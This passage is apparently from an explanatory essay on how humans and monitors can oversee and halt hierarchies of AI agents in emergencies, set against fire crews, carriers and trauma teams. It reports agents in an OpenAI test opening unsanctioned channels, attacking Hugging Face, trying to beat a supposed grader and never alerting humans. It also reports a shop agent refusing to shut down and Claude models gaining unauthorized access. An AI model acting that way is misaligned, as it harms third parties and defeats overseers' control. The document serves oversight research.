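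The hospital's orchestrator could fail in the same way. It might pause all eight workers on Friday night, receive a stream of messages about the Sunday deadline, and let them restart before anyone has checked the allergy record. Software could enforce the pause more reliably than a conversation can. If the database blocked all further copying until a named person confirmed that it was safe, the orchestrator could not end the pause on its own.

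### What did help

Anthropic found that giving Claudius procedures worked better than giving it a boss. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. In the second, its instructions required it to look up both before replying. Prices and delivery times increased but were more realistic. An inventory system that always showed what the shop had paid for each item made Claudius less likely to sell at a loss.

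A second worker also helped more than the manager did. An agent named Clothius took over custom products such as T-shirts, many of which made a decent profit, and this let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic credits the clear division between their roles. These remedies suit routine trade, where the designers know which facts to check, but no procedure required either agent to look up the law on onions.

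Andon Labs has since built larger businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its shops and cafés, where a lead agent directs subagents for purchasing, customers and logistics. The article also reports a trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune magazine tried to break an Andon Labs agent named Vendo. One journalist sent a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff, and Vendo rejected it.

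Vendo had more trouble with the volume of requests than with forgery. When dozens came in at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived barely in time. An orchestrator in an emergency may face the same overload when eight reports arrive together and each needs a decision.

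Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut down and hand control to a human. Refusing may be right when a stranger asks, and the same caution kept the forged letter from working. But given that caution, a hospital administrator who needs to stop the migration should be able to do so without persuading the orchestrator first.

### A group of agents with no orchestrator

From July 7, 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. The agents started with no coordinating layer. Each had its own task, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but many found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages.

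In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. Two of them work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board by July 13. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the attacking agents were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

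A kind of management appeared within hours. The agent that had started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

The group was closer to flat than hierarchical, with several agents leading different projects. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) overstates the order by calling it a "sprawling hierarchy" with a "new boss". Even while the supposed boss was active, about 90 percent of the assignments came from others, and it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face.

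The agents did develop some ways to stop an action, such as announcing plans and waiting for a veto. When one wanted to email a dataset's owner from a compromised account, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But another agent gave its colleagues only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. The vetoes also relied on agents that were taking part in the attack. The agent that blocked the email had found the stolen credentials used to start it.

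Like the shopkeeper, these agents had trouble telling who was giving orders. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, but one seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. The agents adopted these safeguards against impostors before they had any way to check whether the project itself was acceptable.

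### Why the agents joined, and why none told a human

Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The model labeled scoring as the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions for about 30 percent, though the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely. OpenAI's technical report on the incident puts more weight on solutions, describing the attack as an attempt to find or steal them.

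Many agents had a task they could not complete. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, and the 198 that no model had solved (22 percent) made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An orchestrator can put its workers under similar pressure, for example by letting a hospital's worker agent finish only when the old and new databases match.

The agents had also concluded from the benchmark's paper that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI used no such grader. The group put much of its work into defeating this supposed check, and agents who shared the belief exchanged thousands of messages without correcting it.

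Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent decided not to take part at all. None alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that even considered it, and the investigators' analysis gave three reasons:

- Some thought that reporting was not their task.
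- Some saw no easy way to reach a human, and did not look for one.
- Some reported the problem to the message board instead, as if it were a proper authority.

The first reason resembles diffusion of responsibility, although the investigators did not test whether agents in a smaller group would have reported more. The second is the easiest to remove, because a brief can name a person to contact and give the agent a tool for contacting them. The third is more of a problem in a hierarchy, because a worker that reports to a compromised orchestrator may treat that report as sufficient.

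These findings have unusual limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover, agreed a fixed list of seven questions with them and could redact non-public information from their report. The investigators spent six days on site and could not run the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved, and they warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to all of these conditions, and one argued that nobody should call the result independent. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, but the account of the agents' motives is less so.

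### Warnings that people treated as routine faults

OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an earlier message board |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to the cyber evaluation and its message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
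| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations after repairs |
| July 8 | Agents create a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to link its agents to the intrusion. It informs Hugging Face and stops the evaluation |

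Hugging Face, the victim, therefore disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

Staff responded on July 5 by taking the damaged service offline and closing the weaknesses they had found, and they restarted the work two days later. This was a sensible way to handle a routine fault, but the plan depended on agents with separate tasks working separately, and the repairs did nothing to ensure that they would. Within about a day, the agents were communicating again.

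The people who could have questioned the assumption may not have had the facts. Responders had connected the message board to the evaluation on June 27, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board or its significance in early July. The warning's meaning was lost as it passed up the organization, as also happens when agents summarize warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

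The attack had mostly ended by the time anyone at OpenAI understood it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think an unrelated external process probably ended their runs. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, but because many ordinary participants had also stopped, the drop does not show how much the group depended on its coordinators.

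### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and tightened the isolation of its test environments. It also extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training runs and evaluations of its frontier models, and connected the monitors to staff on call day and night. OpenAI's own assessment, made in hindsight, is that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

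A new pausing rule addresses the mistake of June 27 more directly. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Previously, someone had to make the case for stopping. OpenAI is also documenting who may pause a run, listing unauthorized coordination between agents as a trigger for escalation, and building tools that can halt every run of a given kind at once. A hospital could adopt the pausing rule for its orchestrator, so that an unexplained overwrite stops the copying until someone can explain it.

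Part of the cause may be that training agents to work under an orchestrator also makes them better at organizing without one. OpenAI trains its models to launch subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes that some models generalized from this and learned to cooperate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

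### How close each case comes to a novel emergency

Both operators had fewer independent decision-makers than they thought. Anthropic added a second agent to check the first, but on many decisions the two behaved like one. OpenAI relied on thousands of separate agents, and many of them behaved like a group.

The forged minutes come closest to a novel emergency inside a hierarchy. Nobody had prepared the agents for a false board, repeating the usual sales routine would not have exposed it, and giving in cost the shop its income. The supervisor received a correct warning but acted on it only briefly. However, this is one anecdote about a 2025 model, a reporter staged the event to break the system, and the stakes were low because the shop sold snacks. There was also only one worker to stop, so the case provides no evidence about halting seven others in the middle of their work.

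The Hugging Face incident provides little evidence about how a designed orchestrator fails, because there was none. The agents largely created the emergency, and OpenAI's staff faced it. For the staff, it met all three tests: they had not foreseen it, repairing the service and resuming did not help, and carrying on harmed another company. The incident is therefore better evidence about the people overseeing the agents than about how the agents respond to a surprise.

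It does undermine one assumption behind hub-and-spoke designs, that workers are linked only to the orchestrator. The hospital's eight workers all write to the same database, so they could leave one another notes there even if the system diagram shows no links between them. One worker might warn the others about the allergy this way. The workers might also agree to delete the nurses' entries, and the orchestrator would receive only eight reports of success.

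## What human organizations do in emergencies

Fire crews, warship crews and hospitals have faced unplanned events for much longer than AI agents have. They also had live operations to stop and people in danger, which most of the AI experiments lacked. Each of them had to settle who decides what to do if the plan turns out to be wrong, and the orchestrator moving the hospital's records would face the same question.

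### An order that fifteen firefighters ignored

On August 5, 1949, a plane dropped 15 smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, near a small fire in Mann Gulch, Montana. A ranger who had been fighting it alone joined them. Less than two hours later, 13 of the 16 men were dead or dying. Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, reconstructs what happened from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*:

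| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:10 p.m. | The crew lands. The parachute on its radio fails to open, and the radio breaks |
| About 5:10 | The men set off along the south side of the gulch. The foreman, Wag Dodge, comes to see the forest there as a possible death trap and has his deputy, William Hellman, lead them across to the north side and toward the river |
| 5:40 | Dodge takes over at the head of the line. He then sees that the fire has crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead |
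| Minutes later | Dodge turns the crew uphill and tells them to drop their tools. He lights a second fire in the grass in front of them and orders them to lie down where it has burned |
| 5:56 | The heat stops one victim's watch, which gives the official time of the deaths |

Dodge wanted to burn away the fuel before the main fire arrived, and he survived by lying down in the ashes. The other 15 ran for the ridge, up a 76 percent slope, with the flames behind them moving at about 7 miles an hour. Only two got away unburned. The Forest Service's inquiry concluded that the men would have survived if they had followed Dodge, although many people thought the inquiry inadequate.

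According to Weick, Dodge's order to lie down in a fire made no sense to the men who heard it. They had expected a "10:00 fire", one that a crew can surround by ten the next morning, and they kept interpreting what they saw that way. Dodge, their foreman, had stopped to eat and one of the men was taking photographs, so they assumed the fire wasn't serious. Only Dodge had seen it jump the gulch, and most of the men barely knew him.

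The second in command normally walks at the back, repeats the foreman's orders and makes sure everyone has understood them. Nobody did this while Hellman was leading. In the part of his argument that is most quoted and hardest to check, Weick adds that the order to drop their tools took away the men's identity as firefighters, and with it Dodge's authority over them.

Maclean began collecting documents 27 years after the fire. Dodge had died long before, and a member of the inquiry had persuaded three witnesses, including both of the other survivors, to change their testimony about times. When Maclean took those two survivors back to the gulch, their memories of the minutes before they reached safety fitted the physical evidence less well than their memories of what came after. In a 2015 blog post, *Error and Blame, part 1*, a critic asks whether Weick's analysis is reliable enough for the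 large body of theory and advice based on it. The sequence of events is fairly well supported, but nobody can know what the dead men were thinking.

The leader, Dodge, saw the danger at Mann Gulch before his crew did, whereas in the hospital example a worker sees it and the orchestrator does not. Mann Gulch is therefore mainly relevant to the step of stopping the other workers. In the office tests by Sun and colleagues, plainly labelling an action as blocked was enough to prevent it. Dodge's order was just as plain, but it contradicted what his crew believed. A worker told that the new database is empty might likewise take an order to abandon the migration for a mistake or an attack. Dodge had hardly any time to explain his order, but an orchestrator can give a short reason, such as "nurses are already using it", in a few tokens.

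Dodge's solution was also new. Weick found no evidence that Dodge had ever heard of an escape fire, and most of Dodge's experience was in timber, where the tactic does not work. The Forest Service later taught it to its crews, which made the same situation less novel for them, though other surprises remained. In *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) return to Weick's argument because of a 2013 Arizona fire that killed 19 firefighters.

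### Anyone on deck can stop the flights

An aircraft carrier has a much steeper hierarchy than a fire crew, but its most junior sailors have a power that few organizations give people at their level. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, followed two US carriers through training and across the Pacific, under four captains. They often found the formal orders and salutes they expected, but during flight operations people worked as if the organization were nearly flat. Officers from different units planned the next day's flights by arguing and bargaining, and took only rare deadlocks to a superior.

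Events on the flight deck can move too fast for an appeal up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately on seeing a danger. Superiors may review the decision afterward, but they do not punish sailors for being wrong, and they often praise them publicly for being right. The sailor does not have to name the danger or find it in a manual, so the rule also covers dangers that nobody predicted.

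In the sepsis experiment, giving every coder a similar duty made little difference. But sailors, unlike the coders, can see the hazard directly, and the Navy trains them in this duty and rewards them for carrying it out.

Carriers also rely on constant cross-checking. When an aircraft lands, a hook on its tail catches a cable, and the four engines that brake the cable must each be set for the plane's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship may be listening as the crew calls out the settings. Experienced listeners give little attention to the words but react almost instantly to any departure from the usual pattern. By April 1987, the USS Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error.

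That record is impressive but less conclusive than it sounds. Rochlin and colleagues estimate that serious uncorrected errors happen about once in a million settings across the fleet. At that rate, a ship would have about a 37 percent chance of completing a million settings without one. The value of cross-checking is also hard to measure because nobody records the errors that crews correct in time.

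The crew is surprisingly inexperienced, since almost all of it changes about every 40 months and half of the officers leave each year. Rochlin and colleagues credit the ship's performance to continual training, in which nearly everyone is both teacher and student, and to chief petty officers with many years in one specialty. Practice at sea also matters. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks, the risk to people and equipment visibly rose.

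The study did not compare the carriers with less reliable ships, and the researchers call their conclusions preliminary. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that flight operations are only one of the ship's many tasks and do not necessarily represent the rest. The crew had also drilled for most of the dangers. The freedom to stop without permission would help in a novel emergency, but practiced settings and familiar patterns would help less.

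### A chain of command built at the scene

Fire departments often have to assemble their hierarchy after they arrive, whereas a ship's exists before anything goes wrong. Many departments in the United States use the incident command system, a standard set of roles that any responder can fill. One commander oversees sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance. At a small fire, a single officer may do all these jobs. As more crews arrive, the commander hands the jobs to others and may give up command to someone more senior.

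Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied how one fire department used this arrangement and described four ways in which it changes during an event:

- The commander adds roles as the incident grows and removes them as it shrinks.
- People leave one role and take up another.
- Decisions pass to someone with the relevant expertise, even if that person's rank is lower.
- If the response is failing, the commander can pull the crews back and organize them afresh around a new approach.

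The hospital's orchestrator would need to do the last of these on Friday night. The orchestrators that Zhu and colleagues examined often lost track of the task after such a change. A fire commander who withdraws the crews first can count them before starting again, and so knows where they are when the new plan begins.

Flexibility of this kind may depend on people who already know how their colleagues work. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) looked at nine disasters to which the federal government had sent search and rescue teams. They found that incident command worked best when its users belonged to the same community, the demands were routine for them, and few new groups or practices sprang up during the response. They called it a partial solution and doubted that the government's plan to use it as the general principle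 of disaster management would succeed as intended.

The two studies are compatible because they cover different conditions. A single department has trained together, and most of its fires resemble earlier ones, while a major disaster brings in strangers and volunteers and presents problems that none of them has met. A novel emergency in an AI system is more like the disaster, since the problem is new and newly started subagents have no history with one another. If the findings carry over, adopting the titles and reporting lines of incident command would help an orchestrator least in novel emergencies, even though it needs them most then.

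### Surgeons who take over and step back

Trauma teams, whose members are also often strangers, are a more hopeful case. In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied the unit that receives patients at a major trauma center (the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore, according to Knowledge at Wharton). They interviewed 33 staff members and spent more than 250 hours watching the treatment of about 175 patients. A team forms when a patient arrives and typically lasts 15 to 60 minutes. Some of its doctors may have joined the unit only days earlier.

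When asked who led the team, most of the staff named three people, in order of seniority: the attending surgeon; the fellow, a surgeon in a final year of training; and the resident assigned to the patient. Only one of them actively leads at a time. A senior leader can take control from a junior one at any moment and give it back minutes later, but a junior leader cannot take it from a senior one. Klein and colleagues call this dynamic delegation.

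In one case, the attending surgeon sat with some paperwork about eight feet from a car-crash victim while the fellow ran the team. When the patient moaned in pain, the surgeon walked to the bedside, questioned the fellow, ordered some tests and procedures, and went back to the chair. Leadership had passed from the fellow to the surgeon and back within minutes, without any announcement.

A senior doctor is more likely to take over from a junior one when the patient's condition is more urgent or less familiar. These two factors matter most, but senior doctors also tend to delegate less when they like to be in control, have less trust in the junior doctor, or doubt that they could repair a mistake.

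When speed mattered, the decision to suspend flights on the carrier moved down to the nearest sailor, while treatment decisions in the trauma unit moved up to the surgeon. A sailor needs only to see a danger to suspend flights, and is usually the person closest to it. Choosing a treatment for an unfamiliar injury takes knowledge that the surgeon is most likely to have. An organization can therefore give many people the right to stop work and still leave the new plan to one person.

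The surgeon could take over quickly because the patient was in full view. An orchestrator is in a worse position because it would have to read a worker's log before replacing that worker's judgment with its own.

The unit's nurses also pass on bad news. They rank below the residents but often know more, since residents rotate out after a month or two. A nurse who sees a resident making a mistake will say so or fetch the attending surgeon. Residents complain every month that the nurses have too much power, and the senior doctors dismiss the complaints. The hierarchy thus lets experienced people go around their immediate superior, with the approval of those at the top.

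Klein and colleagues saw few conflicts or errors, but they did not measure patient outcomes. In the second round of interviews, they asked people whether the study's tentative conclusions were right, which may have encouraged agreement. The trauma center was also one of the best in the country, and many of its surgeons had helped write the manual that trauma teams follow in the first ten minutes. Less expert teams might handle the constant changes of leader badly.

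### Can control be central and local at once?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would not have expected any of these arrangements to stay safe for long. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems cannot avoid serious accidents because two of their properties require opposite kinds of control.

Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody expects, so the people closest to the trouble need freedom to investigate and act on what they find. This requires local control. He called a system tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack. There is no time for everyone to investigate, so people have to carry out a prepared response together, which requires central control. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control at once, and Perrow held that no organization can provide them.

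Rochlin and colleagues present the carriers as a challenge to this view. A carrier is complex and tightly coupled, yet it combines strict rank with local control. One senior officer described its ways of working as overlays that the crew adds to the formal structure at different times. The trauma unit likewise changes its leader several times an hour. If an organization can switch quickly enough between central and local control, it may not need both at the same moment.

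A defender of Perrow could reply that a good record over several decades cannot show that an accident will never happen. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both sides. A system can be reliable without being safe, which complicates the whole debate. The hospital's eight workers, for example, erase the allergy by copying every row exactly as instructed.

The hospital's system is complex in Perrow's sense, since a failed terminal in one department leads to the loss of an allergy record in another. How tightly coupled it is depends on its designers. A carrier cannot halt operations for long while aircraft in the air are burning fuel, and a wildfire cannot be paused at all, but the migration can wait until Sunday. If the designers let it pause at any time, they create the slack that Perrow argues is missing, and the orchestrator can investigate before it gives any further orders. An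 AI system that controls robots in a fire, or a power grid, would have much less opportunity to pause.

### How threat changes a group

Even an organization with a flexible structure may not use it when people feel threatened. In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that when individuals, groups or organizations are threatened, they take in less information and fewer people hold control. Both effects push them toward the response they have practiced most. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the original article, stresses that a practiced response may be the best available if the new situation resembles the old one. It does most harm when the situation has changed so much that past experience no longer applies.

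People often forget that the theory predicts two different responses to a threat. A group will unite behind its leader if it blames the threat on something outside and expects to win. If it blames itself or expects to lose, the group will become less cohesive, members will dissent and the leader's control will weaken. Mann Gulch fits this second pattern. The threat came from outside, but as the flames gained on the men, they stopped following their foreman. Each of them also reverted to the most practiced response to a fire, which was to run.

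The evidence for this well-known theory is limited. Staw and colleagues reviewed earlier research without adding new data, and much of the work they relied on for individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviews four decades of later studies, finds that many strayed from the theory's core arguments, and calls for research on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) argues that organizations can counter rigidity with practices like those on the carriers and with crew resource management, which trains flight crews to question one another.

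That training addresses a problem similar to how warnings weaken as they pass between AI agents. Weick recounts that before two airliners collided at Tenerife in 1977, a copilot strongly suspected that another plane was on the runway ahead but said nothing as his captain began to take off without clearance. Linguists who studied cockpit conversations from Tenerife and another crash found that junior crew members tended to soften what they said, for example by turning an instruction into a question. Captains were then less likely to act on it. A crew member may weaken a warning before anyone else hears it, whereas the warning in the AI handoff tests faded as one note replaced another.

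### How many workers one manager can help

Passing problems upward also takes up the time of the person at the top. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano published a model of hierarchies in which workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest, the exceptions, to a manager who knows about rarer ones. The number of workers that one manager can serve follows in four steps:

1. Each worker meets one problem per unit of time and solves it alone with probability F. The worker passes it up with probability 1 − F.
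2. A team of n workers therefore passes up n(1 − F) problems on average.
3. Each of these takes the manager h units of time, so together they take nh(1 − F).
4. The manager has one unit of time to give. Setting nh(1 − F) equal to 1 gives the largest possible team:

n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

Suppose that h is 0.5, so an exception takes the manager half as long as the average gap between one worker's problems. The last column applies the same figures to the hospital's eight workers:

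| Share of problems passed up | Workers one manager can serve | Load on an orchestrator with eight workers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 20% of its time |
| 25% | 8 | 100% |
| 50% | 4 | 200% |
| 100% | 2 | 400% |

An orchestrator that is idle four-fifths of the time on an ordinary day can thus get twice as much work as it can handle once half of the problems become exceptions. If each worker meets one problem a minute, the orchestrator will have a backlog of ten minutes' work after ten minutes. A report about lost allergy information that arrives then will wait ten minutes, unless the orchestrator takes urgent reports first. The shopkeeping agent Vendo may have lost track of its orders because of this kind of overload.

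The formula gives an upper limit, and a sensible designer would stay well below it. Exceptions tend to arrive in bunches, so a manager whose average workload fills all their time will often have a queue. Carriers allow for this by running some units below capacity, so that those units can take over the work of one that fails.

Two of the model's assumptions may not hold in a novel emergency. The first is that workers can tell which problems they have failed to solve. On Friday night, each of the hospital's workers may wrongly believe that it has solved every problem it met, and so refer none to the orchestrator. The orchestrator would then appear to have spare time while the damage continued. The second is that the manager is more likely than a worker to have the answer. An orchestrator that wrote the mistaken plan may have less relevant information than the worker that saw the allergy disappear.

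The load can also be smaller than the formula implies, because one decision may settle eight reports that share a cause. An orchestrator that treats them as eight local problems will do eight times the work and miss the cause.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that the first empirical studies supported many of the main predictions of models like this one. Those studies examined topics such as wages, trade and firm growth, so they do not test how a hierarchy copes with a sudden rise in exceptions.

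Urgency and novelty can have opposite effects on how many subordinates each manager should have. In *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, Patacconi models organizations that need to act fast and avoid duplicating work. In his model, when the gains from specialization are large, greater urgency favors flatter hierarchies with more subordinates per manager. In Garicano's model, each manager can serve fewer subordinates when unfamiliar problems become more common. An organization facing an event that is both urgent and unfamiliar therefore needs few layers and small teams, and only a small organization can have both.

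### What carries over to AI agents

In such an event, AI systems have a clear advantage over a fire commander, who has to wait for another officer to drive to the scene, because they can add managers almost at once. An overloaded orchestrator could start a copy of itself, give it the plan and the reports so far, and assign it four of the eight workers. By Garicano's formula, two orchestrators could keep up even if half of all problems became exceptions. But they would have to tell each other what they had found, since the pharmacy's clue might go to one and the laboratory's to the other. They would also have the same blind spots, as three copies of one strong model did in the Hanabi experiment.

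Quick briefing would also make one of Weick's remedies easier to apply. He suggests that a crew can survive the loss of its structure if each member keeps the whole structure in mind and can fill any empty role. People need long practice to do this. An orchestrator could give every worker the full plan, the list of roles and the name of a human to contact, though this would add text to each context window. If the orchestrator then failed, a worker could at least work out which workers were still writing to the database and what instructions each had received.

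But a brief can contain only what someone has written down. Rochlin and colleagues found that the Navy's manuals list past errors and describe individual tasks but do not explain how to make the whole ship run smoothly. Crews learn this from one another at sea. New subagents are like sailors who have read the manuals but never sailed together. They may be copies of one model with the same training, but most of that training is about finishing tasks, and a fresh instance remembers nothing from earlier runs. Developers could train models on team emergencies and, unlike a navy, teach every copy at once.

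Existing relationships may matter less than shared training. The trauma teams did well with members who had just met, because everyone knew what a fellow or an admitting nurse was supposed to do. The crew at Mann Gulch also had clear roles, but these were not enough. One difference is that trauma doctors see a senior colleague take over every day, so the handover is routine even when the injury is unusual. The smokejumpers had never rehearsed anything like Dodge's order. An orchestrator could rehearse too, by sending each worker a harmless order to pause at the start of the job and checking in the database that the worker has stopped writing to it.

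Research that Weick cites found that airline captains whom examiners rated as excellent spent more time building the team when it first met. They counted the flight attendants, gate staff and air traffic controllers as part of the crew, while weaker captains counted only the people in the cockpit. An orchestrator's brief could likewise describe the nurses and doctors as people the job serves and may affect. The pharmacy worker would then have a reason to ask who had entered the newer record before replacing it.

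No one knows whether threat makes AI teams rigid. The theory about humans depends largely on stress, and agents may not have anything like it. Agents can still narrow their attention for other reasons, such as a context window full of reports or a brief that names only one goal, and some keep following an outdated plan even without a threat. Comparing the same team under high and low stakes would be a simple test, but none of the AI experiments described so far did this.

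The habit of speaking up is probably the hardest to transfer to AI agents. Some already do it, such as the AI shopkeeper that warned its manager about forged minutes, but none of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face told a human. On the carriers and in the trauma unit, people speak up because their superiors have repeatedly shown that they will not punish a false alarm. An agent lacks that experience and has only its training and its brief to go on. If that training rewarded completed migrations but not justified halts, it discouraged the agent from speaking up, which the Navy teaches its most junior sailors to do.

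## Where oversight can attach

A junior sailor can halt a carrier's flights because the Navy gives every sailor that power. In a system of AI agents, the designer has to decide who or what gets the power to stop the work, and what information it acts on. There are five main places for it. The table applies each to the hospital on Friday night:

| Place | What an overseer can observe there | What it can stop | Main cost | What it would probably miss |
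|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker | Every row that the pharmacy worker reads and replaces | One action or one worker | Reading eight full logs | A pattern that appears only across several workers |
| Messages and shared files | Briefs, reports and notes | A false claim, before other agents rely on it | A check on every message | Anything that no agent wrote down |
| The orchestrator | The plan, the briefs and eight summaries | All eight workers, if they obey | Low, since there is only one agent to watch | The missing allergy, if no summary mentions it |
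| Tools and permissions | Each attempt to write to the database | Any forbidden type of action | Some legitimate work fails | Harm done through permitted actions |
| The responsible human | Alerts, and what is happening on the wards | The whole migration | Attention and delay | A real alarm among many false ones |

A system can use several of these places at once. Each of the thousand agents Martin describes worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. The only way out was a gateway that passed requests to the model, the team's code and a shared database. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran. A separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline.

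Under these controls, and with no researcher steering, the team produced a proof one-seventh as long as the earlier one. A very large hierarchy can therefore do difficult work under close supervision. But the run was a poor test of how such a system would handle an emergency, because the goal stayed fixed, software could check every step of the proof, and nobody depended on the database while the agents used it.

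### Watching every worker

The best argument for overseeing every agent is that summaries can omit signs of danger. The pharmacy worker's log contains the nurse's entry, the older record that replaced it and the time of each change, but the worker's report may contain only a count.

Until recently, reading everything was too expensive, but monitoring software now makes it practical. Checking each action before it runs can also prevent harm that a log review would only find afterward. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that "auto mode", in which a classifier approves safer actions so that the user does not have to, catches about 83 percent of overeager actions before they run. No monitor catches everything, and capable agents can sometimes evade one.

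The hospital's problem is harder for such a classifier because the pharmacy worker is doing what the administrator asked, copying old records into the new database. A classifier that compares each action with the brief would approve the overwrite. To catch it, the classifier would also need a rule about other people's data, or enough information about hospitals to determine why the row matters.

Briefs can make this kind of error more or less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake had left them with internet access. Their instructions described the environment as simulated and without internet access. In several cases, the models did not stop after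 encountering evidence to the contrary. In its preliminary investigation, Anthropic suggests that they may have interpreted such evidence in a way that let them keep their original belief.

These incidents resemble the hospital's emergency more closely than most experiments do, since the brief was wrong and continuing the task affected real systems. The main difference is that their brief was wrong from the start. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. The hospital could easily make the same change. Once a nurse enters anything, "The new database is empty" is false, but "do not replace anything that a person has entered" still applies.

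Anthropic has also built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This response suits a single agent in a test, but in a hierarchy, ending one worker's task leaves the others running. If that worker is the only one that has detected the problem, the system also loses its best source of information about it. Pausing the pharmacy worker and keeping its log would be safer than ending its task.

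When each monitor watches only one worker, the monitors split the evidence the same way the orchestrator split the job. The hospital would need at least one monitor that reads all eight logs together to connect the pharmacy's clue with the laboratory's.

### Checking claims before they spread

Messages are a natural place to catch a mistake that is about to pass from one agent to others. Xie and colleagues built a layer that intercepts each message before delivery but does not change who can write to whom. It keeps a record of claims, where they came from and whether it has confirmed them. Each message goes through four stages:

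1. **Sorting.** The layer splits the message into individual claims and compares them with those it has confirmed. It passes a claim that follows from them, blocks one that contradicts them, and treats the rest as uncertain.
2. **Choosing what to verify.** A low-intervention policy forwards uncertain claims with a warning tag. A balanced policy verifies only those from influential agents, such as an orchestrator. A strict policy verifies all of them.
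3. **Verification.** The layer looks for outside evidence, and a language model judges the claim. If it remains unresolved, the layer keeps the warning tag.
4. **Delivery or return.** If the message contains a blocked claim, the layer returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes the claim.

The layer kept a planted false claim out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs under every policy. Without it, false claims presented as company policy had corrupted most runs in five of the six frameworks. Investigators can also run the layer on old logs to trace a false claim back to the agent that introduced it.

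However, its rules could block a true warning. Suppose the layer correctly confirmed on Monday that the new database was empty. On Friday the pharmacy worker reports that a nurse has just entered an allergy there. The report contradicts a confirmed claim, so the layer blocks it and asks the worker to rewrite it. Even the strict policy would not help, because it sends only uncertain claims for verification. If the worker keeps repeating the warning, the layer eventually removes it.

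If the layer had never confirmed the Monday claim, the warning would count as uncertain and would reach the orchestrator with a tag or after a check of the live database. Since the layer stores the time of each claim, a designer could make claims about changing conditions expire after an hour. Xie and colleagues tested how well the layer stops false claims, so their 89 percent figure doesn't measure how many true warnings would get through.

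### Tracking delivery, and the cost of delay

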